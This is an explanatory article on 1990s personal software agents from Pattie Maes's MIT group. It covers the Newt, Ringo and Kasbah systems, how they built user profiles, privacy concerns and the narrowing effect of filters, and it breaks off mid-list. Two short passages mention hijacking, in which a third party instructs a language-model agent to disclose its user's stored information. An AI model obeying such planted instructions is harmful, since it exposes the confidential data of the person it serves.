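# Early personal software agents: user profiles, serendipity and delegation

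## What a personal software agent was

A personal software agent is a long-running program that acts for one person, partly on its own initiative, using what it knows of that person's preferences. Researchers built many such programs in the 1990s. The best known came from the Media Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the computer scientist Pattie Maes led a group working on them. Her group's agents sorted electronic mail, arranged meetings and picked out news and music, and by 1997 they also negotiated over second-hand books and CDs. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a paper on present-day agent software, traces the wish for such help back through J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 article on "man–machine symbiosis", in which he imagined computers forming hypotheses and making decisions together with their users. Maes aimed more modestly to help people who had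 more to read than they could manage.

### Too much mail and too little training

In the early 1990s, anyone with a network account could receive email and read Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards divided by subject into "newsgroups". Even experienced users struggled with the daily volume of messages from both, according to the 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*. Meanwhile, people with no training were buying computers in the same shops where they bought stereos. In her 1995 *Scientific American* article *Intelligent Software*, Maes pointed to the video recorder as a warning. All over the world, its clock blinked twelve because owners could not set it.

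Maes criticized direct manipulation, the dominant style of interface, in which the user starts and sees every action, as when dragging a file into a folder. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term in 1982, as he recalled in the public debates printed as Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). He listed its features as rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and a response on the screen within a tenth of a second. Its attraction is that the computer does nothing without the user's knowledge. Maes objected in her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* that direct manipulation "requires the user to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events" (quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database). She thought this would have to change if untrained people were to make effective use of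 future computers and networks.

Three years later she made the case more fully. Twenty years earlier, a computer had held what its one user put there, and each file stayed where that user left it. A computer connected to the Web gave access to a vast, unstructured collection that other people kept changing. People also had more and more things to keep track of. Those with too much to do hand some of it to students or assistants, and she expected them to do the same with software.

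Maes's complaint about overload was stronger than her complaint about untrained users. Better-designed screens, which Shneiderman was working on, might have been enough for untrained users, but a clear display of four hundred messages still leaves four hundred messages to deal with. Maes made the same point by saying that she would not repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. A National Academies report on the planned national information infrastructure quoted her 1994 passage and attributed the underlying argument for a change to many people in industry and research.

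### The 1994 programme

The alternative was called indirect management. The user and the agent would both start exchanges, monitor events and carry out tasks, much as a manager and a personal assistant do in an office. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the 1994 article, lists two questions that Maes asked about any such design. The first, about competence, was how the agent acquires the knowledge it needs to decide when to help, what to help with and how. The second, about trust, was what would make a user comfortable delegating a task to it.

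She found that two existing approaches fell short on both competence and trust. In one, users wrote their own rules, for instance to sort mail. Such an agent was only as competent as its owner's programming, which the owner also had to trust. In the other, engineers gave a program expert knowledge of a subject and of its users' tasks, as they did for a system that helped people use the Unix operating system. This took a huge amount of work, and the knowledge stayed fixed afterwards. Users also had to rely on a program that a stranger had built and whose limits they might not know.

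Maes proposed to start the agent with very little knowledge and let it learn. It could watch and imitate its user, take praise and correction, accept explicit instructions, and ask other users' agents for advice. She said the work had to involve a lot of repetition, so that the agent had something to learn from, and the repeated pattern had to differ between users, because a programmer could just as well build in a pattern that everyone shared.

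These conditions are hard to reconcile with the claim, also recorded in the Brandeis notes, that agents could assist with a virtually unlimited set of tasks. Her examples are mail, meetings, news, books, films and music, which people deal with often and in their own way. People choose a house or a surgeon only a few times in their lives, so an agent that learns by watching would have little to learn from.

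### The systems

The main systems from Maes's group followed one another within a few years:

- **1993, the meeting scheduler**, which learned how its user accepted, declined and rearranged meetings.
- **1993, Newt**, which filtered Usenet news after training on articles its user liked and disliked.
- **1994, Maxims**, which watched its user deal with mail and suggested what to do with each new message.
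- **1994, Ringo**, which recommended music liked by people of similar taste, and whose technique Maes and others took into a company, first Agents, Inc. and later Firefly.
- **1996, Kasbah**, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners.

Many others followed her lead. In *Interface agents*, Middleton (2002) surveyed dozens of systems, many inspired by this early work, and found them hard to compare. Researchers had no common standard for reporting results, and those who ran trials with real users ran them inconsistently. There is therefore much better evidence about what people built than about how much it helped.

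### Four features and five test cases

By then people used the word "agent" for much more than these programs. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, listed the "myriad ways" researchers used it, starting with an agent that acts like a backseat driver and makes suggestions at every turn. Millier (1997), in *Software Agents*, a tutorial for interface designers, called much of the excitement about agents pure hype.

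Maes's 1997 definition was fairly strict. A software agent is personalised, because it stores its user's habits and interests. It also takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Her group's page at the MIT Media Lab gives nearly the same list. She added that an agent acts on the user's behalf. These programs usually became personal by adapting, but adaptation is a poor test of what counts as an agent, because Maes included Kasbah's agents, which took their prices and deadlines from their owners. Acting for someone is a better criterion, so a personal software agent is a program that runs continuously, is personalised, takes initiative and acts for someone.

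| Program | Runs continuously | Personalised | Takes initiative | Acts for someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail rule the user wrote | Yes | As far as the user wrote it | No | Yes |
| Search engine of the 1990s | Its indexer may | No | Its indexer may | No one in particular |
| Thermostat | Yes | One number | Within a fixed rule | Whoever is in the room |
| News filter (Newt) | Yes | Yes, by learning | Yes | Yes |
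| Bargaining program (Kasbah) | Until a sale or the deadline | Yes, by instruction | Yes | Yes |

A mail rule comes close to being a personal software agent. Suppose an executive writes a rule that forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. The rule works day and night for one person, but the executive had to take all the initiative, first noticing the habit and then programming the rule. Some mail packages offered such rules as agents, though Maes thought they barely justified the name. A learning agent could notice that the user always forwarded these messages and offer to do it.

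Maes told MIT News that a "user bot" works for one person and knows that person's interests, while a "task bot" does a job that is useful to everyone on a network, such as indexing the Web. A search engine's indexer may run continuously and choose which page to visit next, but it doesn't work for any particular person, and the search page does nothing until someone types a query.

The thermostat is harder to exclude, because it runs all winter and switches the heating on without being told. Maes and her colleague Alan Wexelblat had also taught a broader definition, quoted by Millier, in which an agent is a computational system with goals, sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world) that decides for itself what to do and when. With its set temperature, thermometer and switch, a thermostat comes close to meeting that definition. It falls outside the narrower class because it holds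 so little information about anyone.

Maes herself was willing to accept an agent nearly as simple as the thermostat. In Edge's *Intelligence Augmentation*, an interview from the 1990s, she wished for a monitor in the refrigerator that would remind her to buy milk as she drove past the supermarket, and said it would not need to be intelligent. It differs from the thermostat only in its connection to her errands and her two-year-old's appetite. These cases support Millier's conclusion that agency is a characteristic software has to varying degrees.

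### Why "agent"

Maes chose the word "agent" partly because it suggests the risk of delegating. She told Edge that whoever or whatever takes on a task may not do it exactly as you would have. A travel agent works for you and knows some of your preferences, but you might do a better job yourself if you had the time. Maes also wanted to get away from the idea of software as a tool, which sits idle until somebody picks it up.

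The loss of accuracy did not trouble her much. In a 1995 interview that Elon University reproduces, she said that agents "will always make mistakes", as will any person you give a task to. By 1997 she avoided the terms "intelligent agents" and "autonomous agents" because she found them more trouble than they were worth, although two years earlier she had published under the title *Intelligent Software* and run a group named Autonomous Agents.

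### Filtering and committing

How much it matters that an agent does a job differently depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In 1995 Maes distinguished agents that search for information or watch a topic from agents with "the authority to perform transactions" or to represent people in their absence. A filter such as Newt leaves the last step to its user, who can skip a dull article it recommends. When a questioner in 1997 raised cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing, so she had deliberately worked on problems where an error, such as a wrong Web page, was "not a big deal".

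That defence is fair for filters, though a reader cannot go back to an article the filter never showed. It is weaker for Kasbah, where the bargaining agent takes the last step itself by agreeing a price, and the buyer then expects to receive the goods. Users were protected here because little was at stake, since Maes's example was a used record worth about ten dollars. That protection depended on the goods, so the same program would need another defence if it were selling a car.

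An agent commits its user when another person can reasonably rely on what it did, whether or not money is involved. A meeting scheduler that accepts an invitation commits its user to being there. A mail agent that deletes a message may do real damage, but it has promised nothing to anyone. Maes anticipated problems with commitments early. Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which she predicted that people would ask who is responsible for an agent's actions, and gave as one example an agent that buys something its user does not want.

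### What became of them

Most of these systems remained research prototypes. Firefly was the main commercial venture, and Microsoft agreed to buy it in April 1998. Microsoft's announcement (1998) did not use the word "agent". It described Firefly's products as privacy technology that would give people control over the personal information that Web sites received. But Tech Monitor, reporting in 1999 that Microsoft would close the Firefly site because its use was dwindling, said Microsoft had wanted the company's agent technology for user preferences. The technology and the engineers went into Passport, Microsoft's system for signing in to many sites with one account. Other parts of the research continued under other names. Maes saw some of the work on watching users appear in the assistant in Microsoft's Office 97, and recommender systems continued for many years to use collaborative filtering,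 the technique behind Ringo and Firefly.

The agents of the mid-2020s are meant to give similar help but work differently. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how text continues) chooses actions such as browsing, messaging or paying. Newt scored articles against a stored profile and could do little else; Maes said in 1995 that each useful agent had only one area of expertise. A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary words and works out the steps, so the same program can plan a journey and answer mail. An agent that stops when the task is done and keeps no information about the user only partly meets the 1990s definition.

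The wider range brings a weakness that the early filters did not have. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes hijacking, in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to pass on confidential information. Newt could not take instructions from an article, so a misleading Usenet post could at worst have skewed a Newt profile. The paper's strongest objection is to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance.

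Maes was still optimistic about personal automation when Rogers telephoned her in January 2025, but she was scathing about how companies were pursuing it. "Extremely naive" engineers, she said, were building systems that were "not at all optimized for human-design issues". The agents were still easy to trick, and users trusted answers they should have doubted. She thought the recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period in which funding and interest in the field decline. This is one designer's judgement, and she offered it before many of the agents now in use existed. It repeats the distinction she made in 1994 between competence and trust, since by her account the engineers had worked hard on competence and neglected trust.

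## How an agent builds a profile from past choices

On competence, Maes asked how an agent comes to know enough about its user to help. Her group tried three approaches between 1993 and 1995. Newt kept a list of weighted words drawn from news articles that the user had rated. The mail and calendar agents stored whole situations, each with the action the user had taken. Ringo kept people's ratings of musicians and looked for listeners whose ratings agreed. Each of these records is a user profile, the agent's stored model of what its user likes or does. All three approaches are based on the assumption that past choices are a good guide to what the person will want next.

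### Newt's weighted words

Newt, short for "News Tailor", began as a master's project under Maes. Sheth (1994), in *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering*, took its basic method from document search, where programs represented a text by its words and gave each word a number for its importance. Newt first removes punctuation and common words such as "the" and "if", and counts how often each remaining word occurs. The count, known as the term frequency, is a poor measure of importance by itself, because a word like "government" may be frequent in almost every article. Newt therefore multiplies it by the inverse document frequency, which is high for words that few articles contain:

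weight of a word = term frequency × log(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of articles in the newsgroups the profile covers, and n is the number of those that contain the word. Suppose a profile covers 1,000 articles, of which 10 mention "missile" and 500 mention "government", and one article uses each word five times. With logarithms to base 10, "missile" gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10 and "government" gets 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A word that occurs in every article gets a weight of zero, since log 1 is 0, so "China" would have no weight in a newsgroup where every article mentioned it.

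The result is a vector, a list of numbers with one weight for each word. Newt rescales every vector so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, which stops a long article from scoring well merely because it repeats its words. A profile is a vector of the same form. To compare a profile with an article, Newt multiplies the two weights for each word they share and adds up the products.

Suppose a user's profile gives "china" a weight of 0.8 and "trade" a weight of 0.6, and an article gives "china" 0.6 and "missile" 0.8. Only "china" occurs in both, so the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The highest possible score is 1, for an article whose weights match the profile exactly.

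Articles also have authors, newsgroups and places of origin. Newt treats each of these as a separate field with its own vector, works out a similarity for each field in the same way, and combines them:

total score = sum over all fields of (field weight × field similarity)

Each profile has its own field weights, which add up to 1, because one reader may care mostly about the subject and another about who wrote the piece. In a sample profile Sheth printed, keywords had a weight of 0.7, newsgroups 0.2 and locations 0.1. A keyword similarity of 0.48 would add about 0.34 to the total.

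Newt learns by relevance feedback, which means that it changes the profile according to the user's positive or negative ratings of the articles shown. The user clicks a plus or a minus sign, and Newt adjusts every word in the article:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × feedback × weight in the article

The feedback is +1 for a single positive rating and −1 for a negative one, and the learning rate sets how far one rating can move the profile. With a learning rate of 0.1, a positive rating of the article about China and missiles has this effect:

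| Word | Profile before | Weight in the article | After the rating | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| china | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| trade | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| missile | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The same article would now score about 0.55 instead of 0.48. But the user never asked for news about missiles, and "missile" is now in the profile, so a story about missiles in another country would get a small positive score instead of zero. "Trade" has dropped from 0.60 to 0.57, although the user expressed no view on it, because rescaling makes every weight relative to the others. If the user gave ten such ratings in one session, the article's score would rise to 0.86, and "missile", at 0.46, would outweigh "trade", at 0.35.

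Real profiles also picked up words unrelated to their topic. Sheth's sample profile was evidently about Ukraine's nuclear weapons, and its heaviest words were "ukraine", "nuclear" and "weapons". But "somewhat" appeared further down with the same weight as "tactical", followed by "inherited" and "encouraged". These words happened to occur in articles the user had liked, and were rare enough in other articles to get a high weight.

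A negative rating has the opposite effect and can be just as indiscriminate. If the user in the example had clicked the minus sign, the article's score would have fallen to about 0.40. "Missile" would have entered the profile with a negative weight, and the weight of "china" would have fallen too, even if the user objected only to the missiles. Sheth let users avoid this by highlighting a paragraph before rating, so that Newt learned only from the words in that paragraph. They could also rate the author alone.

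Newt could also learn from articles it had failed to find. A user who came across a good article while browsing could show it to the agent and give it a positive rating. Sheth recommended a higher learning rate for such examples because the user had made an effort to find them. If the article came from a newsgroup that none of the agent's profiles covered, Newt started a new profile from it. An agent normally held several profiles, each covering some of the user's interests, and a genetic algorithm replaced the less successful ones.

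### Newt's trials

Sheth recruited nine volunteers, preferring people who already spent a lot of time on Usenet, and asked them to use Newt every day for two weeks. He reported results for six of them who used it for more than half that time. For each session he plotted the share of articles rated positively, the share rated negatively, and the difference. Results improved fairly consistently for three people and less clearly for a fourth. The other two people's results showed no pattern.

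This is weak evidence that the profiles were learning. The program crashed and lost some data, and some volunteers tried out "what-if" ratings or forgot to rate articles they had enjoyed. Sheth had no comparison group, so the trial cannot show whether the agents improved or the readers got better at directing them. This is a real concern because volunteers who already understood how the text processing worked quickly got a lot of use out of Newt, and Sheth cited two of the three clearest improvements as examples. Maes, however, had hoped that learning agents would help people without training.

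Volunteers also had trouble telling what effect their ratings had. Newt scored articles overnight, because counting words took too long to do while someone waited, so a rating changed nothing until the next day. When a user asked why the agent had chosen an article, Newt could show only the article's score. Sheth suggested that a later version might store the five words that had contributed most to the score.

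Sheth had more control in a set of simulated tests. In one, an imaginary graduate student named Lee wants articles about China for a term paper. The profile started with one newsgroup and no keywords, so the articles came up in random order. Sheth gave a positive rating to each article about China and repeated the search. He measured precision, the share of retrieved articles that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant articles that were retrieved. Both improved sharply after the first round of ratings and continued to improve over the next two.

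By then "china" was the heaviest word in the profile, at 0.58, followed by "pakistan" and "hong" (from Hong Kong). "Bhutto", presumably for Pakistan's prime minister at the time, ranked above "deng" and "beijing". These words reflect what the news about China happened to contain that week, and few outsiders would choose them to describe an interest in China. They would become less useful as the news changed. Sheth used the same articles throughout, so some of the improvement probably came from articles that had already trained the profile.

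Lee then changed his topic to Russia but kept the same profile. The profile improved again, but much more slowly, because the words about China were still in it. Suppose a simplified profile contains only "china", with a weight of 1, and the user gives positive ratings to articles that contain only "russia". At a learning rate of 0.1, the two words have equal weight after about ten such ratings. At that point an article about Russia alone scores 0.71, but an article that mentions both countries equally scores 1. Sheth noticed this effect in his own test. The half-changed profile suited neither Lee's old interest nor his new one, because it favoured articles about both countries, which he might not want at all.

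Sheth concluded that relevance feedback was good at homing in on a steady interest but poor at following a change. He therefore replaced the single profile with specialised profiles that competed, so that the Chinese one could die out while a Russian one took over.

### Remembering cases

An agent that handles mail and meetings needs a different kind of profile, because it has to predict what its user will do with a message or an invitation, and a list of favourite words helps little with that. For these tasks, Maes and Kozierok (1993) used memory-based learning in *Learning Interface Agents*. Their agents stored each situation with the action the user took, without summarising the user's habits, and looked up the most similar past cases when something new arrived.

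The mail agent described each message by features such as its sender, its recipients, the words in its subject line, and whether the user had read or replied to it. If the user saved a message from a mailing list in a folder, the agent stored that description together with the action "save in this folder". When another message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from every stored message by adding up the differences on each feature.

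The agent gave some features more weight than others. It regularly went through its stored cases to see which features were associated with particular actions. The sender counted heavily if messages from a given sender nearly always ended up in the same folder, while the length of the recipient list counted for little if it made no difference to the action. The agent also used past actions to measure the distance between two values, so two senders were close if the user had treated their messages alike, whatever their names were. This work was slow, but the agent could do it at night or over lunch, and it could still use a new case as soon as it had stored it.

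The agent then took the closest few cases, for instance five, and let each of them count towards the action the user had taken in it. It predicted the action with the highest total. It also calculated how confident it was:

confidence = [1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ N

N is the number of cases the agent consults. Within a set maximum distance, n₁ is the number of cases with the predicted action, and n₂ is the number with any other action, or one if there are none. The distance to the closest case with the predicted action is d₁, and the distance to the closest case with a different action is d₂. If the result is below zero, the agent sets it to zero.

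Suppose the five cases closest to a new message all lie within the maximum distance. The user filed four of those messages, the closest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted one, at a distance of 0.6. The confidence in "file" is 1 − (0.05 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.92. If the user had filed three and deleted two, with the closest filed message at 0.4 and the closest deleted one at 0.5, the confidence would be about 0.47. Lack of experience also lowers confidence. With only two filed messages and one deleted message in range, at the original distances, it would be 0.50, because only three of the five cases were close enough to count.

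The confidence score measures how well the nearest cases agree and how near they are. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.92 does not mean that the agent will be right 92 times in 100. Someone has to check separately whether confident predictions are usually correct. This matters because the agent compares the score with thresholds the user has set to decide whether to suggest an action, carry it out or do nothing.

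Maes and Kozierok made that check with simulated users. They ran seven calendar agents through several months' worth of invitations, clashes and rescheduled meetings. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they assigned high confidence to most of the correct ones and low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. In a graph of about fifty predictions by one representative agent, confidence tended to rise over time for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones.

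These results show that the method can work when the user's choices follow a consistent pattern. Maes and Kozierok gave no overall percentage of correct predictions, and they had only just begun testing the calendar agent on people in their own office. They expected real users' "inconsistencies and idiosyncrasies" to slow the learning down. Later mail programs give some idea of the accuracy that was possible. Middleton recorded that MailCat, which compared messages with existing folders using word vectors like Newt's, picked the right folder 60 to 80% of the time when it offered one choice. When it offered three, the right one was among them 80 to 98% of the time. Another program, Re:Agent, reached about 97% with a nearest-case method, but it only had to sort mail into "work" and "other".

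Because the agent kept the cases themselves, it could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar messages the user had handled the same way, which is much easier to follow than one of Newt's scores. It could also drop old habits by deleting its oldest cases when the memory was full. A group at Carnegie Mellon University was building a calendar assistant that reduced past meetings to a decision tree and a neural network. Maes and Kozierok argued that their method might predict better because it discarded no details, although each prediction took more computing.

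Users could correct these agents or train them directly. When the calendar agent made a wrong suggestion, it asked whether it had misjudged the importance of some person or topic, and adjusted its ratings based on the answer. To train the mail agent, a user could make up a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder. The agent treated the blank features as matching anything. Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much weight to give invented examples relative to real ones.

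A new agent still started with an empty memory. According to MIT News, it could ask on a bulletin board what other users' agents would do in the same situation. Over time it learned which agents were good sources on which subjects.

### Ringo and other people's tastes

Ringo relied on other people's ratings from the start. A program in 1994 could count the words in a news article, but it could not listen to a record and judge whether it was good. Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, therefore used a method that ignores the music itself and recommends items liked by people whose past ratings resemble the user's. They thought of this method, now known as collaborative filtering, as automated word of mouth, with thousands of acquaintances instead of a few.

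Ringo emailed each new user a list of 125 artists, and the user rated the familiar ones from 1 ("pass the earplugs") to 7 (a favourite the user could not live without). Ringo chose some artists because many people had already rated them, so that the new user would have something in common with others. It chose the rest at random to give every artist a chance. The instructions were to rate artists by how much one liked listening to them and to ignore skill or originality.

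Ringo then measured how closely each pair of users agreed. The standard measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite tastes to +1 for matching ones and compares each rating with that person's own average. Shardanand and Maes changed it to compare each rating with 4, the neutral point on their scale:

similarity = Σ (x − 4)(y − 4) ÷ √[Σ (x − 4)² × Σ (y − 4)²]

Here x and y are two people's ratings of the same artist, and the sums run over the artists that both have rated. The change matters for someone who rates only music they like. If that person gives only 5s, 6s and 7s, the standard formula treats a 5 as a sign of dislike because it is below their average. The modified formula treats it as mild approval, which matches Ringo's label for a 5, "Good Stuff".

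To predict a rating, Ringo takes every user whose similarity is above a threshold and calculates a weighted average:

predicted rating = Σ (similarity × rating) ÷ Σ similarity

Suppose Ann wants to know whether she would like Tori Amos, and only two other people have used the system:

| | Beatles | Bee Gees | B-52s | Tori Amos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 2 | 6 | ? |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
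| Cleo | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Ann's ratings differ from 4 by 3, −2 and 2, and Ben's by 2, −3 and 2. Their similarity is 16 ÷ 17, or 0.94. Cleo shares Ann's love of the Beatles but, unlike Ann, likes the Bee Gees, and her similarity to Ann is 0.66. The predicted rating is (0.94 × 7 + 0.66 × 3) ÷ (0.94 + 0.66), or about 5.4. A plain average of Ben's and Cleo's ratings would have been 5. If the threshold were 0.7, Cleo's rating would be excluded and the prediction would rise to 7, the same as Ben's rating.

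Shardanand and Maes tested several versions on the profiles of 1,000 users. They removed a random fifth of each person's ratings, which left an average of 106 per person, then predicted the missing ratings from the rest and measured the error. As a baseline, they used each artist's average rating from all users. They paid special attention to ratings of 1, 2, 6 and 7, because people mostly want to hear about music they will love or hate.

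| Method | Average error, all ratings | Average error, strong likes and dislikes | Ratings it could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's average rating | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Squared differences between users | 1.0 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Standard correlation, no threshold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Correlation around 4, threshold 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Correlation between artists, threshold 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

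The baseline did respectably overall but predicted strong opinions poorly. Most artists averaged about 4 because their admirers and detractors cancelled out, so its predictions were always lukewarm. On ratings of 6 or 7 it was off by 2.1 points on average. Correlation around 4 cut the error on strong opinions by a third and could still make a prediction for nine ratings in ten, so Shardanand and Maes judged it the best overall. The last method in the table compares artists instead of people. It predicts Ann's rating of Tori Amos from her ratings of artists whose scores tend to rise and fall with Tori Amos's. This method was slightly more accurate but often had too little data to make a prediction.

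A stricter threshold did little for accuracy. With the standard correlation, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 left the error on strong opinions at 1.3, while the share of ratings that Ringo could predict fell from 95% to 41%. Shardanand and Maes suspected that no method could get the error much below 1, because the same person would probably rate the same list differently on another day, though they had not measured by how much.

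Ringo did not work until it had many users. It opened to the public on 1 July 1994, and in the first weeks users wrote in to complain about how poor it was. After seven weeks it had 1,900 users, and more and more people were calling it "unnervingly accurate". Even so, many newcomers were disappointed until they had rated a second or third batch of artists. The letters are a biased sample, since people who gave up early had little reason to write again, but the tests also showed that errors varied less when predictions drew on more people.

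Paul Resnick and colleagues were also working on this idea, with a system that predicted how much readers would like Usenet articles. *GroupLens* (1994) describes the system's rule as "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". Shardanand and Maes reported that their methods did better than GroupLens's on Ringo's data, though those data were about music and GroupLens dealt with news.

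### Who else can read the profile

Collaborative filtering requires people to send their ratings to someone else's computer. Ringo's replies gave no information about the people whose profiles its recommendations were based on, and reviewers could choose whether to sign their names. GroupLens let readers submit ratings under pseudonyms. This did not make the predictions worse, because the method only has to link ratings from the same person. But a pseudonym gives limited protection to someone with a long and unusual list of ratings. One Ringo user had rated 772 artists, and a friend might well recognise that person from the list alone.

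Newt could work without sharing profiles, but its volunteers still worried about privacy. In Sheth's questionnaire, most wanted to keep their profiles to themselves and release only what they chose. Sheth agreed that profiles had several malicious uses, notably junk mail, and recommended encrypting them and storing them on the user's own machine. In his trial, though, volunteers logged in remotely to a computer at MIT, where Newt did all the filtering. The design also let users save a trained agent and give it to someone else, which would hand over its profile as well.

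The privacy risk depends on what the profile contains. Anyone who opened a Newt profile could see its owner's interests in the list of words. A mail agent's memory was more revealing, because it held a description of each message and what the user had done with it. Sheth also described Doppelgänger, an MIT system of 1993 that gathered information about a person from many sources, including a badge that transmitted the wearer's location and a sensor that recorded when people logged in. Other programs could then retrieve its conclusions about that person. This could make a news filter more useful, for example by having business news ready first thing in the morning, but it also made information about a person's movements available to programs that did not need it.

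Encryption and local storage protect a profile from outsiders as long as the agent itself does not disclose it. Newt could not disclose its profile, but an outsider who hijacks a language-model agent can ask it for what it has stored about its user, along with any other confidential information.

### What a choice leaves out

All of these methods treat a choice as evidence of a preference. It is often good evidence, but it does not show why the person made the choice. A reader who approves of the article on China and missiles may care about arms control or may just have enjoyed the writing. Newt credits every word in the article in both cases. Highlighting a paragraph helps if the reason lies in a topic, but Sheth admitted that keywords could hardly capture humour, satire or gossip, and that it was almost impossible to tell a liberal editorial on the budget from a conservative one by its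 words alone. Ringo could pick up differences of quality that Newt missed, because its ratings came from people who had heard the music, but those ratings did not record why two people had agreed. If Ann loves a band for its lyrics and Ben loves it for its drummer, they may disagree about the next album.

A large language model can often recognise satire or a political slant from the whole text, so this limits today's agents less. They still have to work out which of an article's features made the reader choose it.

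Recorded actions can be misleading even about what a person did. *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars* reports a two-month study in which seven people in an academic department attended only 52% of the 381 entries in their calendars. They left routine meetings in the calendar when something else came up, or kept an entry as a reminder of an obligation even though they knew they would miss the appointment. An agent that learned from such a calendar would learn what its user writes down rather than what the user does. Repeated actions can also mislead an agent. Middleton mentioned the program Eager, which watched for repeated actions and offered to automate them, but sometimes made macros out of small, unimportant patterns.

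The obvious alternative to observing users is to ask them for ratings. Middleton pointed out that ratings are easier to learn from than observed behaviour, but that users are unwilling to put much effort into training software. Sheth considered sparing them that effort by counting a long time spent in front of an article as a positive rating. However, a Newt user could read an article to the end, decide that it had been a waste of time and click the minus sign. A timer would record the same half hour as approval, even if the reader had spent it making coffee. Records of what people open or how long they stay miss this kind of regret, which ratings can capture, at least when it comes soon enough.

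Choices also go out of date. The Russia test showed that an old interest fades slowly from a word profile. The mail and calendar agents removed old choices more cleanly by deleting their oldest cases, but age is a crude test of whether a case still matters. An agent that kept only six months of meetings, for example, would have no record of last year's annual conference when the next invitation arrived. An agent cannot easily tell a habit that has ended from one that is merely infrequent. Maes and Kozierok planned to look for better ways to discard old cases.

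The hardest gap to fill in a profile concerns things the user never had a chance to choose. Ringo's error figures cover only artists that people knew and chose to rate, since the instructions told them to skip the rest. Ringo was meant to recommend artists they did not know, and its accuracy there could have been better or worse than the table suggests. Newt had a similar problem. Users could not rate an article that scored too low to appear, so if the profile undervalued a subject, their ratings would never correct it. Sheth asked his volunteers to search the newsgroups themselves for good articles that their agents had missed, which would have exposed such mistakes but required the work that the agents were supposed to save them.

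## Whether a learned filter narrows what its user sees

Critics of learned filters, and some of their designers, thought that the gaps in a profile would grow as the user went on rating articles. Their argument has three premises:

- The agent shows its user what the profile favours.
- The user can rate only what the agent shows.
- Positive ratings strengthen whatever the profile already favours.

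The conclusion is that the selection shrinks with each round of ratings, even if the user's tastes stay the same.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a reader likes politics and sport equally, clicks the plus sign on half the articles about each, and leaves the rest unrated. By chance, more of the first few ratings are for articles about politics, so the profile starts with weights of 0.55 for politics and 0.45 for sport.

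Each week the agent shows 100 articles, which it divides between politics and sport in proportion to the squares of their weights. This favours the topic with the larger weight. In the first week the squares are 0.3025 for politics and 0.2025 for sport, so politics gets 60 articles and sport gets 40. The reader likes 30 of the politics articles and 20 of the sport articles, and the agent resets the weights in proportion to those likes, to 0.60 and 0.40.

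| Week | Weight of politics | Politics articles shown | Sport articles shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 83 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 100 | 0 |

By the fifth week sport has disappeared, although the reader still likes it as much as politics.

This result requires more than the three premises. If the agent divided the articles in proportion to the weights, politics would get 55 articles every week and the profile would not change. The agent also counts positive ratings without allowing for how many articles it showed on each topic. Correcting for that would show that the reader liked half the articles on each topic, and the imbalance would disappear. Newt ranked articles by score and added to the profile with every plus, so the same imbalance could grow there. But a Newt user who clicked the minus sign on the other half of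 the articles would have cancelled most of it out.

### Tunnel vision and cartoons

Maes herself told Edge that people should always do some browsing of their own, because a reader who let an agent choose every article risked "tunnel vision". The agent would supply more of what the reader liked, the selection would get narrower, and "in the end you read just one type of story". She thought designers could prevent this through the interface.

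Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, went further in *Agents of Alienation*, calling the whole idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". One of his practical objections was that an agent's model of its user's interests would be "a cartoon model", through which the user would see "a cartoon version of the world". In his example, an agent treats an interest in Balinese ritual as an interest in travel and recommends a travel game show.

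The selection in this example has not shrunk, since travel is a broader subject than Balinese ritual. But the agent has put the user's interest in Balinese ritual into too crude a category, and a greater variety of travel programmes would not correct that. Lanier also called the model self-reinforcing. A user who sees only travel programmes can respond only to them, so the responses seem to confirm the category.

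How crude the cartoon is depends on the technology. Newt's keywords were already more specific than "travel", and a large language model could describe an interest in Balinese ritual in a full sentence. But the model would still have to infer that interest from what the user had done or said, so Lanier's point about self-reinforcement holds up better than his point about crudeness.

### Chislenko's reply

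Alexander Chislenko worked at Firefly, the company that sold Ringo's technique. He said the objection he heard most often was that filtering would end serendipity, meaning the discovery of something both unexpected and valuable. Chislenko (1997), in *TECH: Filtering, push, and serendipity*, a message to a mailing list, gave four answers:

- Choosing well among options is what intelligence consists of, and more intelligence has usually been useful.
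- Chance may be the best way to find an occasional gem when there is no better method, but a much better method would leave little use for it.
- People could have made the same complaint about trains and cars, because passengers cannot wander about and bump into nice people. Anyone who wants to wander can still walk.
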